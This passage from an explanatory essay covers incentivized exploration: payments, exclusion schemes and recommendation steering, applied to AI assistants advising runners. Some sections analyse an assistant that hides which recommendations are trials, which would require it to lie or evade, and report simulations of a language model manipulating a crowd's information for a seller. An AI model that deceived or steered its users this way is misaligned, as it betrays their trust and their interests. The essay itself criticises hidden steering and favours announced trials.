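| 20% | 0.600 | 0.066 | 0.534 |
| 1/12 (planner's cut-off) | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.750 |

Above a belief of about 48%, users explore without being paid.

The money can come from the users, as long as the charge doesn't depend on what they choose. At the planner's cut-off, each of the ten users pays 0.75 and gets it back only if they explore. Starting from a belief of one half, the average user pays in and gets back only about 0.06 points, measured in the same way as the payoffs, and the average payoff rises from 1.153 to 1.358.

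Keller and colleagues observe that, at the planner's cut-off, the benefit of one more experiment to the person making it is 1/N of its cost. The subsidy there must therefore cover 1 − 1/N of the cost, which is half with two users, 90% with ten and 99% with 100. A provider could also refund this share at every belief, which is slightly more generous but doesn't require the provider to calculate anyone's private benefit. Each user would then bear 1/N of the cost and make the same comparison as the planner.

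The refund has to match the number of people who can use the result. If a group of ten gets an 80% refund, exploring stops being worthwhile at a belief of 1/7, which would be right for a group of five. With a 99% refund, the ten would keep exploring until their belief fell to 1/102, as if there were 100 of them. With a full refund they would never stop, because even a tiny chance of a breakthrough is worth something when trying is free. In a population of 10,000, the correct refund is 99.99%, so it is easy to set it too high.

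### What a limited budget can achieve

People who choose only once can't use what they learn from exploring later, so a payment has to cover their whole expected loss. In *Incentivizing Exploration* (2014), Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg ask how much a payer with a fixed budget can achieve with such people. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015), Han, Kempe and Qiang restate and extend the model.

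Users arrive one at a time, see all earlier results, and choose the option with the highest expected payoff plus payment. To get a user to try an option with expected payoff y when the best option has expected payoff x, the payer must offer x − y. After each user, the problem ends with probability 1 − γ, so about 100 users arrive on average when γ = 0.99.

Let b now stand for the budget and a for the lost payoff, both as shares of what a planner who chose for everyone would achieve. If all users value money equally, the formula of Han and colleagues for a fixed budget simplifies to

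a = (√γ − √b)².

This is the most a payer who uses the best policy can lose in any problem of this kind. The table gives the guarantee for γ = 0.99.

| Budget, as a share of the planner's payoff | Guaranteed share of the planner's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 92% |

The first payments achieve the most. These figures come from an especially hard type of problem, which Han and colleagues call "diamonds in the rough". Users have one safe option and a practically unlimited supply of untested ones. Each untested option has a tiny chance of being extremely valuable and is otherwise worthless, so the payer may have to finance many failures before anybody finds a good one.

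Everyday problems can require much smaller payments. For the 20 one-week runners, the planner's total is 127.5 points on average. Without payments, all 20 runners stretch and get a total of 100 points, or 78% of the planner's total. A single payment of 1 point, less than 1% of the planner's total, is enough to reach that total.

Under the policy behind the guarantee, the payer decides at random, before each user arrives, whether to pay for exploration or let the user choose freely. Suppose the payer values a point of payment as much as a point of payoff. Then paying and not paying are equally likely. A runner who chooses freely stretches and gets 5 points. A paid runner gets 4 points on average from strengthening, and the payer spends 1, which leaves 3. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, the same as if every runner had explored and nobody had been paid. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater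 exploration, research finds*, describes this as the gains on one side balancing the losses on the other. The remaining loss comes from delay, since only about half of the users explore.

Total payments can grow much more slowly than the number of users. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, Wang and Huang study short-lived users who each choose the option with the best average result so far. They show that paying users to explore can keep both total regret and total payments on the order of log T, where T is the number of users. They also prove that no method can keep regret this low in every case while paying substantially less.

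Suppose again that strengthening works for 70% of runners and stretching for 50%, and that a success is worth 1 point. Under one of their methods, payments total at most about 750 points for 10,000 runners and 1,120 for a million, not counting the first trial of each routine. In the smaller population, the unlucky start described earlier causes an average loss of 300 points, which is less than this maximum. In the larger one, the average loss is 30,000 points, so payments are clearly worthwhile. Actual payments could be well below the maximum in both cases.

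These payments compensate people for how bad an option looks, which may differ from how bad it is. After that unlucky start, the payer must offer a full point to get someone to try strengthening, even though it is the better routine. People will choose stretching without being paid, and each person who does adds to the regret.

### Exclusion from shared results

When the same users return many times, access to other people's results can replace money as an incentive to explore. In *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026) design a scheme called CAOS in which users who stop cooperating lose this access. They have in mind navigation apps, hospitals that pool trial data, and AI agents that work on similar problems.

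In every round, each member compares what they can expect from staying in the group with what they could get alone. Anyone who would do no better by staying leaves for good. The others choose the options the scheme assigns them and prove to one another that they did. They exchange results only after this proof, and only with members who complied. Finally, everyone forwards the results they received, so that all members start the next round with the same information.

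Members prove what they chose before exchanging results, because otherwise someone could take the safe arm, collect the others' results and leave.

Barnea and colleagues prove that following the scheme is a Nash equilibrium. In an extended version, following it is best even after somebody has broken the rules. At least two members notice any violation, so a single witness can't usefully hide it, and the group then ends all cooperation.

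If the scheme assigns everyone the same option in each round, no member has more regret than they would in a group that always cooperated. With the UCB algorithm, for example, the main part of each person's regret is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so in a group of ten it is about a tenth of what it would be if that person were alone.

The guarantee is weaker if some members have to explore more than others. Suppose ten people would each have a regret of 100 working alone. A scheme picks one of them at random to do most of the exploring, with a regret of 200, while the other nine have about 22 each. The average is only about 40, but the person picked would rather leave. The scheme then has to pick someone else, who also leaves, and so on until everyone works alone.

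Exclusion is a more precise punishment than the collective one that Hörner and colleagues study, because CAOS keeps results within the group and the other members can carry on without the offender. Exclusion could help even in the exponential bandit. At a belief of 20%, a member of a cooperating group of ten can expect 1.057 points per unit of time, while someone excluded from its results would take the safe arm and get 1. If an excluded user has no other way to hear of a breakthrough, staying is better at every belief down to the planner's cut-off.

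A shared assistant could run such a scheme, since it already acts as an intermediary between its users and could decide whose questions to answer from the pooled results. But Barnea and colleagues assume that choices and results are verifiable, for example because the environment signs them digitally. Software agents might meet this condition when they run code, but a runner can't produce a signed record showing that their knee hurts less. Exclusion also wouldn't deter one-time users. And a provider would find it hard to defend withholding what it knows about an injury from people who didn't contribute.

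### Paying for the wrong trials

Some subsidized exploration would have happened anyway. Without any payment, the ten users in the exponential bandit, starting from a belief of one half, would do 29% of the exploration that the planner wants, though much more slowly. In *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020), a platform that paid nothing and always exploited did well on real data but did worse than paid exploration in some artificial cases.

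A payer can reduce this waste by watching what people choose for their own reasons. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) proposes paying only for options that people have rarely chosen and would probably not choose next. If each option is the favorite of at least a share p of users, total payments stay below a fixed limit no matter how many users arrive.

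That limit can be very large because it contains the factor e^(2/p), which is about 55 if every option is the favourite of at least half the users, and about 485 million if the smallest share is 10%. Options that suit only a few people are therefore the hardest to pay for efficiently, and people are also least likely to test them in their ordinary choices. The guarantee is much better if the payer knows p or if users fall into a limited number of types.

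The right subsidy is also smaller for such an option. If a result would help only three of the ten users, those three should get a refund of two-thirds and stop exploring when their belief falls to 1/5. A 90% refund would keep them exploring until it fell to 1/12, even though the other seven users can't use what they find.

People also value money differently. Han and colleagues give the example of a professional photographer who may refuse to use a worse camera for a discount that an amateur would accept. If the payer knows how much each user values money, the cheapest policy is to make offers only to those who value it most. For a knee exercise, people with little money could then take most of the risks. The results could also be less useful, because those people may differ from other runners in age, work or health.

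### Payments and honest reports

People who are paid to try an option may rate it more favorably. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (2019) models this as a bias that grows with the payment. The payer and later users see only the reported score and can't tell how much of it is bias. For example, if runners get a voucher for trying a strengthening routine worth 4 points, they might give it an average score of 5.

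This problem may be manageable if the bias is limited. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to infinitely many similar options, such as every possible length of an exercise session. With its algorithms, both regret and total payments grow more slowly than the number of users. If the options differ in only one respect, a thousand times as many users would mean roughly a hundred times the regret and payments.

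Outright lies are harder to deal with. Han and colleagues show that a payer who sees only the results, not which option each user tried, can't get users to make the best choices. For example, a runner offered payment to try strengthening exercises could stretch instead, feel better and still claim the payment.

*The Importance of Being Honest* considers a researcher who can fake a success. Where honesty is achievable, the payer should reward later successes, even if only the first one matters to the payer. Someone who has had a real success is more confident of having another, so the later reward is worth more to an honest researcher than to a cheat. An assistant could similarly pay runners who report that they are still improving after three months, and pay nothing for a good first week. But this would miss the results of everyone who gave up early, which also matter.

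There is a further loss when the payer can observe neither people's effort nor their ability. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) finds that the payer will then typically have less able people stop exploring too early, which wouldn't happen if only effort or only ability were hidden.

### Who should pay

Charging all users equally works well in the model because nobody can leave. But a subscription to an assistant is voluntary, so a user could cancel, avoid the charge and still hear about a breakthrough from friends. People who rarely need advice would have the most reason to cancel.

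A provider might fund exploration with its own money if exploring would win it customers. In the example of two competing assistants, the one that explores could win its first user by paying slightly more than 1 point, and from then on it could offer 6.5 points. The payment is worthwhile only if the rival can't see the result. If the companies had to share their data, each would prefer to let the other pay.

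Sellers of new products have a stronger reason to pay, and they may pay too much. Bergemann and Välimäki (2000), in *Experimentation in Markets*, study a new product of unknown quality whose performance everyone can observe. In a single market, price competition leads buyers to try it more than is good for society. In a related model, QuantEcon's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning* finds too much experimentation when people are pessimistic about the product and too little when they are optimistic. If exercise equipment makers paid for the trials an assistant recommends, users would probably test too many doubtful products and too few cheap routines that nobody sells.

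That leaves the state as the natural payer for trials of exercises, diets and other options that nobody owns. Steele compares the problem to research funding, where agencies want long-term ideas but applicants often prefer safe projects in popular fields. A public fund could pay for trials and let every assistant use the results. But it would have to decide which options to test, and it might know less about users' questions than the providers do.

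### Credits, insurance and free trials

An assistant's provider could pay users in usage credits, which cost it less than cash if it has spare computing capacity. Credits are worth most to people who already use the assistant heavily, so the results would come disproportionately from them. The provider could make the credits depend on a follow-up report, since other users learn nothing from a trial that nobody reports.

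It could also insure users against a bad result. The table shows the smallest payment that would persuade a one-week runner to try strengthening (8 points or nothing) instead of stretching (5 points).

| Form of payment | Amount if the belief is 50% | Amount if the belief is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment for trying | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Insurance, paid only if it fails | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Bonus, paid only if it works | 2.0 | 42.0 |

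All three forms cost the payer the same on average, 1 point at a belief of 50% and 4.2 points at 10%. Insurance suits people who worry about the worst case. Restoring the full 5 points after a failure would make trying strengthening completely safe, but at a belief of 50% it would cost 2.5 points on average, more than twice what is needed. Insurance also gives users a reason to report failures that didn't happen, and a bonus gives them a reason to invent successes. At low beliefs the bonus has to be so large that the temptation to lie would be severe. A fixed payment gives no reason to misreport the result, although a runner could still take it without doing the exercises.

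A bonus is more practical when a team works on the same problem and can verify its success. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) finds that dividing the credit according to each person's effort at the moment of the breakthrough is enough to make the team explore efficiently, so the members don't need a full record of their earlier work.

Free trials are already common in business, and they can help the seller explore too. *Experimentation in Two-Sided Markets* (2015) shows why a platform may charge special introductory prices to learn how strongly its two groups of users attract each other. A free session with a physiotherapist would spare a runner the fee for trying strengthening exercises, but the runner would still risk wasting a week.

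Software is better suited to free trials. When a user asks for a piece of code, the assistant could write a second version with an unfamiliar method, run both at the provider's expense and deliver the one that works better. The user loses at most a little time, and the provider sees the result directly, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's report.

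## Steering exploration through recommendations

Payments work only if somebody can fund them and check what people did. An adviser that knows more than any of its users can sometimes get them to explore without paying them. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) and *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) independently show how.

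A runner who hears "try strengthening" can't tell whether the adviser has had good news about strengthening or wants somebody to test it. If good news is likely enough, the runner does best to follow the advice. Economists call such a recommendation incentive-compatible, meaning a self-interested user who knows how the adviser produces it still does best to follow it.

### How hiding a result makes a trial possible

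In the earlier two-option example, option 1 was worth 4 to 8 points and option 2 was worth 0 to 10. When everyone could see the results, nobody tried option 2 if option 1 gave the first user more than 5 points.

Suppose that only the adviser sees the results, and that it recommends option 2 to the second user whenever option 1 has paid less than 6. A second user who gets this recommendation can work out that option 1 paid between 4 and 6, or 5 on average. Option 2 is also worth 5 on average, so the user has no reason to refuse. The chance that the second user tries option 2 rises from 25% to 50%.

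The third user may hear the same recommendation for two reasons. Either the second user tried option 2 and it was better, or option 1 yielded a little more than 6 and nobody has tried option 2 yet. Following the advice gains points in the first case and loses points on average in the second. The adviser can add cases of the second kind until the user is only just willing to follow, which here means having the user test option 2 whenever option 1 yielded up to about 7.5. The fourth user can then test option 2 in all the remaining cases. From the fifth user on, the adviser knows both payoffs and recommends the better option.

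The table shows average payoffs, calculated from the conditions of Kremer and colleagues.

| User | Everyone sees all results | Adviser steers |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 6.13 | 6.00 |
| Third | 6.38 | 6.00 |
| Fourth | 6.38 | 6.47 |
| Fifth and later | 6.38 | 6.87 |

The second and third users do only as well as they would have by taking option 1 without any information, because the adviser gives up the whole benefit its information could have brought them in order to run the trial. By the fifth user, the total gain exceeds these two users' losses.

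Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy for this kind of problem always has this form, with a threshold that rises from one user to the next. The number of users who explore stays below a fixed limit however large the population is. In a small population, the adviser should skip the trials with the largest average losses. If option 1 yields 8 points, trying option 2 loses the user 3 points on average and gains each later user only 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if more than 15 users will follow.

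Steering fails if option 1 can't turn out badly. If everyone knew that option 1 was worth at least 5, the second user would ignore a recommendation of option 2, because it could not reflect bad news about option 1. The 20 one-week runners are in this position because they all know that stretching is worth 5 points and nobody has tried strengthening, so the adviser has no information to withhold.

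### Starting with the adviser's own research

Che and Hörner show how an adviser can get started in such a case by finding something out itself. Suppose the provider of an assistant reviews the medical evidence before the first runner asks. If strengthening works, the review has a 20% chance of proving it. If strengthening doesn't work, the review proves nothing. With proof, the assistant recommends strengthening to everyone. Without proof, it still recommends strengthening to a randomly chosen share of runners, which Che and Hörner call "spam".

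The largest share that runners will still believe is

α = (1 − c)ρp / (c(1 − ρp) − p(1 − ρ)),

where p is the runners' starting belief, c is the belief they need before they will try strengthening, and ρ is the chance that research proves a good option to be good. With p = 50%, c = 62.5% and ρ = 20%, the share is 23%. A runner who gets the recommendation then believes with exactly 62.5% confidence that strengthening works. If the review had a 50% chance of finding proof, the share would be 43%. With no review, it would be zero.

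In the full model, the adviser makes few such recommendations at first and more over time, because users think it increasingly likely that good news has arrived. If none has, the adviser eventually becomes too pessimistic about the option and stops. A provider that launched a new option with many enthusiastic recommendations would lose credibility when it most needed users to trust it.

### Hidden persuasion

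Real results are noisy, so one trial rarely settles a question. Slivkins describes a general method for such problems, called hidden persuasion, which mixes a few trials into many honest recommendations. With probability ε, the adviser recommends an option it has chosen to test. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best given its information.

Suppose option 1 pays 1 point with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, and the adviser knows which it will pay. Option 2 is worth 0.5 points on average. An honest adviser would recommend option 2 only when option 1 pays nothing, which is 40% of the time. This adviser also recommends option 2 in a share ε of all cases, whatever option 1 pays.

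A user who hears "option 2" gains 0.5 points by following if option 1 yields 0, and loses 0.5 if option 1 yields 1. The first case has a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6ε. Weighted by these probabilities, the net gain from following is 0.2 − 0.3ε, which is positive when ε is below 2/3 and zero at 2/3, where the user loses nothing on average by following.

| Trial rate | Users sent to option 2 | Share of these who would have done better with option 1 | Average payoff |
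|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.067 | 44% | 9% | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 38% | 0.68 |
| 2/3 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

No other messages could persuade more than 80% of users to take option 2 in this example. (If payoffs can't exceed 1, trying option 2 after option 1 has paid 1 teaches nothing useful, so the example shows only how far users would follow.)

Slivkins's general theorem guarantees much less. Let G be the adviser's current estimate of how much better option 2 is than option 1. The theorem requires

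ε < ⅓ · E[G · 1{G > 0}],

where the term in brackets counts only the cases in which option 2 looks better. In the example, G is 0.5 with probability 0.4, which makes the average 0.2 and the limit 0.067.

The difference arises partly because the theorem has to cover every rule for choosing trials. An unfavorable rule might recommend option 2 only when option 1 pays 1, and option 1 only when option 1 pays nothing. These trials do additional harm by replacing honest recommendations of option 2. Following the recommendation is then worth 0.2 − 0.5ε, so the limit on ε is 0.4.

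The rest comes from a simplification in the proof. The exact condition for this rule divides 0.2 by 0.5, while the theorem divides it by 3. Dividing by 3 keeps the condition simple but makes it stricter than necessary, because the exact divisor is never more than 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An adviser that knew its users' beliefs and its own rule could calculate the exact limit and run ten times as many trials.

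The theorem also covers repeated use. The first few users take option 1, and after that each user is part of a trial with probability ε. In the trials, the adviser can follow any bandit algorithm. A value of ε that is safe at the start stays safe, because the average in the formula can't fall as the adviser learns more.

The need to persuade users slows learning. If one user in 15 takes part in a trial and the algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of users, the guaranteed limit on total regret is about four times as high as it would be without that need. Slivkins calls this increase the "price of incentives", and it can be arbitrarily large if users are almost sure that the untested option is worse.

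### Showing people different results

Some people won't follow a recommendation without evidence. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing each user the real results of certain earlier users. The platform chooses which ones before any results come in, so it can't pick flattering results. Each user also sees everything those earlier users saw, and so doesn't have to guess why they chose as they did.

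In the simplest version, the platform divides early users into small focus groups, and each member sees only the earlier results from their own group. In some groups, one option does badly by chance and members switch to the other. Later users see the results from all the groups, which cover both options even though nobody explored on purpose. An unlucky start in one group does not discourage the other groups from trying that option. The separate assistants in Hedden and Raghavan's comparison would have a similar effect if somebody combined their records.

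This version wastes trials because the platform fixes the size of the groups before it knows how close the options are. Immorlica and colleagues therefore add a middle layer of users who each see the results of one set of groups. If one option is much better, it looks better in every set, and these users all choose it. If the options are close, different options look better in different sets by chance, so the middle layer tests both further. When the number of users grows 100-fold, total regret grows about 22-fold in the simplest version, 14-fold with one middle layer and 10-fold with many layers, which matches the best rate a planner could achieve.

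Immorlica and colleagues argue that this is as transparent as such a scheme can be, because each user sees all the history that could have affected the results they are shown. Users can also be slightly optimistic or pessimistic, but once they have seen 100 results for an option, the theory requires their estimate to be within about 0.6 percentage points of the average.

The groups must also stay separate. If everyone hears about the experiences of a few early users, such as celebrities, all the groups may follow them in choosing the worse option. A popular forum thread about knee exercises could have the same effect.

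### Many options, unknown beliefs and outside information

The basic theory has few options and assumes that the adviser knows what users believe. Research from 2025 and 2026 relaxes both assumptions.

An exercise plan can vary in length, weight, speed and many other features, and the result of one plan is evidence about similar ones. Sellke had shown earlier that the number of users needed to collect the first useful data can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Geometry Meets Incentives*, Schiffer and Sellke (2025) find that this depends on the shape of the set of possible plans. If the set has corners, the plan that looks best may sit at a corner, and a little new information won't change which plan that is. If the set is a smooth ball, a little information shifts the best-looking plan slightly in an untested direction. The results of that plan justify a shift about twice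 as large, and so on, so the number of users needed grows only as a power of the number of features. However, the adviser must still know the users' common starting beliefs.

Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) drop this requirement in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*. In their model, users may hold conflicting beliefs that the adviser doesn't know, but no user knows exactly how many people asked before them. The adviser's swap regret limits how much a user can expect to gain by ignoring the advice. Swap regret is the total amount users would have gained if everyone told to choose one option had chosen another instead. Suppose an assistant recommends strengthening to 2,000 runners, who would have gained at most 100 points in total by stretching instead. A runner who is equally likely to be any of the 2,000 can then expect to gain at most 0.05 points by ignoring the advice.

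If the assistant had recommended strengthening to only 100 runners, the possible gain would be a full point each. The result therefore holds only if users believe that every option has a reasonable chance of being best, and so expect the adviser to recommend it fairly often. With a million users, each user's uncertainty about their place in the order must also span well over 1,000 positions. Most people who ask a chatbot about their knee don't know how many others have asked, but they may know that a treatment is new.

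Outside information is harder to deal with. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example in which option 1 is worth anything from 0 to 1, and option 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each user has a 50% chance of having privately seen all earlier results. If those results show that option 1 is worth 0.7, the users who have seen them know that option 2 is worse on average and will refuse to try it. The adviser can't tell who these users are, so it can't recommend option 2 in a way that everyone will follow. An adviser limited to recommendations that everyone will follow never tests option 2 when option 1 is worth more than 0.4, so in 24% of all cases it never finds the better option.

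The adviser can still succeed in this example if it doesn't require every user to follow its recommendations. Chakarov and colleagues allow it to send other kinds of messages, and assume only that users avoid options that are clearly worse given what they know. But the researchers also find cases where no message works. The problem is likely to be common for AI assistants, because their users can search the web, ask friends or consult another assistant.

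### A language model that steers a crowd

In *Steering the Herd* (2025), Arghal, He and colleagues study an adviser that knows no more than its users but controls how accurate their information is. People decide one after another whether to choose an option, such as a new restaurant. Each gets a private message and sees what earlier people chose. The adviser can pay to make the messages more or less accurate, but it can't lie or leave facts out, and everyone can see how accurate the messages are.

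An altruistic adviser puts the most effort into its messages when the public is undecided. When the public leans one way, it makes messages just accurate enough for each person's choice to reveal what they learned, which helps those who come later. A biased adviser that wants people to choose the restaurant whether or not it is good may instead make messages too inaccurate to change anyone's choice. Suppose the public is 65% confident that the restaurant is good, and messages are normally 70% accurate. An unfavorable message would lower a person's confidence to 44%, and they would stay away. If the adviser reduces the accuracy to 64%, an unfavorable message lowers it only to 51%, and they still go. From then on, everyone goes whatever their message says, so nobody learns anything from other people's choices.

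Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the adviser and customers considering a new car. When the car was bad and the adviser wanted to sell it, the customers' welfare fell by 40–50%. The adviser's choices of accuracy were within 10% of the mathematical optimum at most levels of public belief. The simulated customers overreacted to messages that contradicted their beliefs.

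The simulations included no people. The adviser never learned how the purchases turned out, so the simulations tested its power over a crowd rather than exploration. They do show that a provider with fairly mild control over information could help people learn or stop them from learning, without lying.

### Whether an assistant should explore on its users

Some services already run such trials. Kremer and colleagues report that a co-founder of the navigation app Waze acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a road because it lacks information about that road. They describe this as "sacrificing" some drivers for the benefit of others. A driver may lose ten minutes this way, but someone who follows bad advice about an injury or a career can lose much more.

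The adviser can steer exploration without saying anything false. The theory assumes that users know the general rule, including how often the adviser runs trials, but the adviser has to hide whether a particular recommendation is a trial. This is easy for a map or a ranked list because users can't question it. But a user can ask a chatbot, "Do you know of anything that would probably be better for me?" During a trial, the truthful answer would be yes, so the chatbot would have to lie or refuse to answer. If it refused, it would also have to refuse when the truthful answer was no, or the refusal would reveal the trial.

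Incentive compatibility is also a low standard of loyalty, because it ensures only that users do no worse than if they ignored the advice. At a trial rate of 2/3 in the example above, users average 0.6 points, the same as if they always took option 1. They would average 0.8 if the adviser used its knowledge to benefit the person asking. People generally expect that loyalty from a doctor or a lawyer, and many probably expect it from an assistant. Self-interested users would switch to a rival assistant that had the same information and gave honest advice. Steering therefore works best when people can't learn what the adviser knows from another source.

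Users' scepticism limits the number of trials, but it protects only sceptical users. Che and Hörner find that a platform with many naive users, who follow any recommendation, may do best to recommend untested products aggressively. The people who understand the system least would then bear most of the risk. A disclosure in the terms of service would do little to change this. As an example of dubious consent, Che and Hörner cite LinkedIn, which paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit over repeated invitations it sent to people in users' address books.

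A provider could ask for real consent by inviting users to join a programme in which some recommendations are trials and nobody learns which. People who join a blinded medical trial agree to something similar. However, a self-interested user would decline, because they would still benefit from the participants' findings. Free-riding would move from the choice of exercise to the choice of whether to take part. Excluding users who decline from the results would prevent this, but it would be as hard to defend as in Barnea and colleagues' scheme.

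The best argument for steering is that everyone may expect to gain from it. Kremer and colleagues point out that if users don't know their place in line, the rule that's best for the average user is also best for each of them. In this section's first example, with 100 users, each could expect 6.84 points with steering and 6.37 if everyone saw all the results. Someone who asks an assistant hundreds of questions a year might reasonably accept a few trials in return for better answers to the rest.

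This argument is weaker for people who rarely ask or who know they are among the first to ask about something. It also assumes a lost point is equally bad for everybody. A week of unsuitable exercise may be a nuisance for a 25-year-old but do lasting damage to a 70-year-old with a worn joint. The assistant could leave vulnerable people out of its trials, but the results would then be weaker evidence of what is good for them.

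### Announcing the trial instead

The assistant could tell the runner that stretching has the better record, that few people have tried strengthening, and that a week's trial and a short report would help others. Runners who care only about their own knees will decline if strengthening looks worse. Trials then depend on runners who are paid, curious, generous or nearly indifferent between the two routines.

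A large population may not need many volunteers. If 1% of 10,000 runners agree to try a routine and report back, the assistant gets 100 results. If the routine works 70% of the time, the success rate in those results would be within about 9 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. That is enough to show that the routine beats one known to work 50% of the time.

Announced trials also don't require the assistant to know more than its users, so they still work if runners search the web or consult a competitor. Their main weakness is that volunteers may be fitter or more optimistic than other runners, which would make strengthening look better than it is for most people. Hidden trials avoid this if the assistant picks people at random and they follow its advice. An assistant could also randomly assign routines to people who have agreed to try either.

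An announced trial fits much better with what AI companies have promised. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

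A hidden trial conflicts with both of these. The model would withhold its assessment that another option looked better for the user, which could change the user's choice. A hidden trial also fits poorly with faithfulness to intent, because a runner who asks what is best for their knee is not asking which routine most needs testing. The assistant can ask whether the runner would like to help others by testing a routine.

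Under the Spec, models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and always recommending the favourite could keep thousands of people on a worse routine. This is a reason to look for volunteers, but hardly to deceive anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also criticizes many of its new examples for having obvious answers that don't help in difficult cases. A difficult case here would be whether an assistant should even mention an untested routine to somebody who is in pain and only wants to know what works.

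## Varying the advice on purpose

Once some users are willing to take part in trials, an assistant still has to decide what they should try and how many should try it. Variation in advice is useful diversity when the expected value of the information it produces exceeds the loss to the people who receive the advice. Much of the variation in an assistant's answers doesn't meet this standard.

Suppose an assistant tells half of the runners to stretch their calves every morning and the other half to begin each day with a calf stretch. The wording varies, but everyone does the same exercise, so nobody learns anything about the alternatives. If the assistant instead sends half of them to strengthening but never receives their results, or has no rule for changing its advice in response, those runners take a risk that does nothing to improve later advice.

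Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, so someone has to specify which differences matter. A model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one message. A common way to get more varied text is to raise the model's temperature, which makes it pick less likely words more often, but according to research that Rios-Sialer cites, this adds more incoherence than novelty.

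### How many people should try something new

Suppose 1,000 runners a week ask the assistant for a routine. Option A works for 60% of them. Nobody has tried option B, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the assistant sends 50 runners to B, it can expect 25 of them to succeed instead of 30.

If the assistant then knew B's success rate exactly, it could switch everyone to B whenever B was better. B has a 40% chance of being better, and if it is, it is better by 20 percentage points on average. The average gain is therefore 8 percentage points, or 80 successes a week.

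Fifty results are nearly as useful as knowing the exact rate. The table shows the average gain if the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule after the first week and then recommends whichever option looks better.

| Results for B | Successes lost in the first week | Average gain in each later week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 69.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 77.7 |
| 400 | 40 | 79.7 |

Going from 50 results to 400 loses another 35 successes and adds only 2 a week, so it takes more than 17 weeks to make up the loss. The best number of trials is about 35 if the assistant will use the answer for one more week, and about 250 if it will use it for a year.

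These gains depend on people reporting back. If only five of the 50 runners do, the average gain falls to 62 a week. If people report successes more often than failures, the assistant may switch everybody to a worse routine. If B were already known to work at most 55% of the time, no trial would be worthwhile, because no result could make B the better choice.

Companies face the same problem when they test two versions of an email on some of their customers and send the better one to the rest. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive the best number of people to give each version when both are equally uncertain:

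n = √(N·k/4 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4, with k = (s/σ)².

Here N is the total number of people, s is the standard deviation of individual results, and σ is the standard deviation of the different options' averages. When each result is a success or a failure, s is about 0.5. If success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each version should go to 232 people out of 10,000, or to about 2,480 out of a million, which is only about 11 times as many trials for a population 100 times larger.

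Conventional significance tests often need far more people. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points with the usual settings would take about 9,800 people in each of the two groups, for a total of nearly twice the whole population of 10,000. Such tests guard against concluding that two options differ when they don't. Feit and Berman point out that this mistake has little effect on profit, since it doesn't matter which of two equally good options a company chooses. By their formula, testing each version on 232 people loses 53 successes on average compared with always using the better version, while picking a version without a test loses 564.

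The average loss in Feit and Berman's model grows with the square root of the population. Slivkins gives a higher rate, T^(2/3), for exploration fixed in advance, but that rate is for the worst case, while Feit and Berman average over all the differences they consider likely.

### When a thousand people ask at once

Thompson sampling, a widely used alternative to a fixed trial, gives each option to users in proportion to the probability that it is the best. For each user, the assistant draws a random success rate for B from its current probability distribution for that rate, and recommends B if the draw is above 60%. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains that this method keeps trying every option that could plausibly be the best and gradually drops the others.

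At first there is a 40% chance that B is better than A, so Thompson sampling sends about 400 of the 1,000 runners to B and loses 40 successes. If runners instead asked one at a time and reported back immediately, a failure by the first runner to try B would lower the next runner's chance of getting B from 40% to 16%, and a second failure would lower it to about 6%. When everyone asks before any results arrive, the assistant can't make these corrections.

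Other rules for balancing exploration and exploitation can do worse with simultaneous users. The table compares them for the first week.

| Rule | Runners sent to B | Average loss in the first week | Average gain in each later week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend the current favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic rule (UCB) | 1,000 | 100 | 79.9 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw for everyone | All or none | 40 | 32.0 |
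| Thompson sampling, separate draws | About 400 | 40 | 79.7 |
| Trial with 50 runners | 50 | 5 | 77.7 |

The optimistic rule sends everybody to B because everybody has the same information and the rule contains no randomness. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example with several untested options that look equally good on average. An optimistic rule sends all the agents to the most uncertain one, so nobody tries the others. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) repeats this criticism and mentions teams of software agents designing circuits in parallel as a case where coordination matters.

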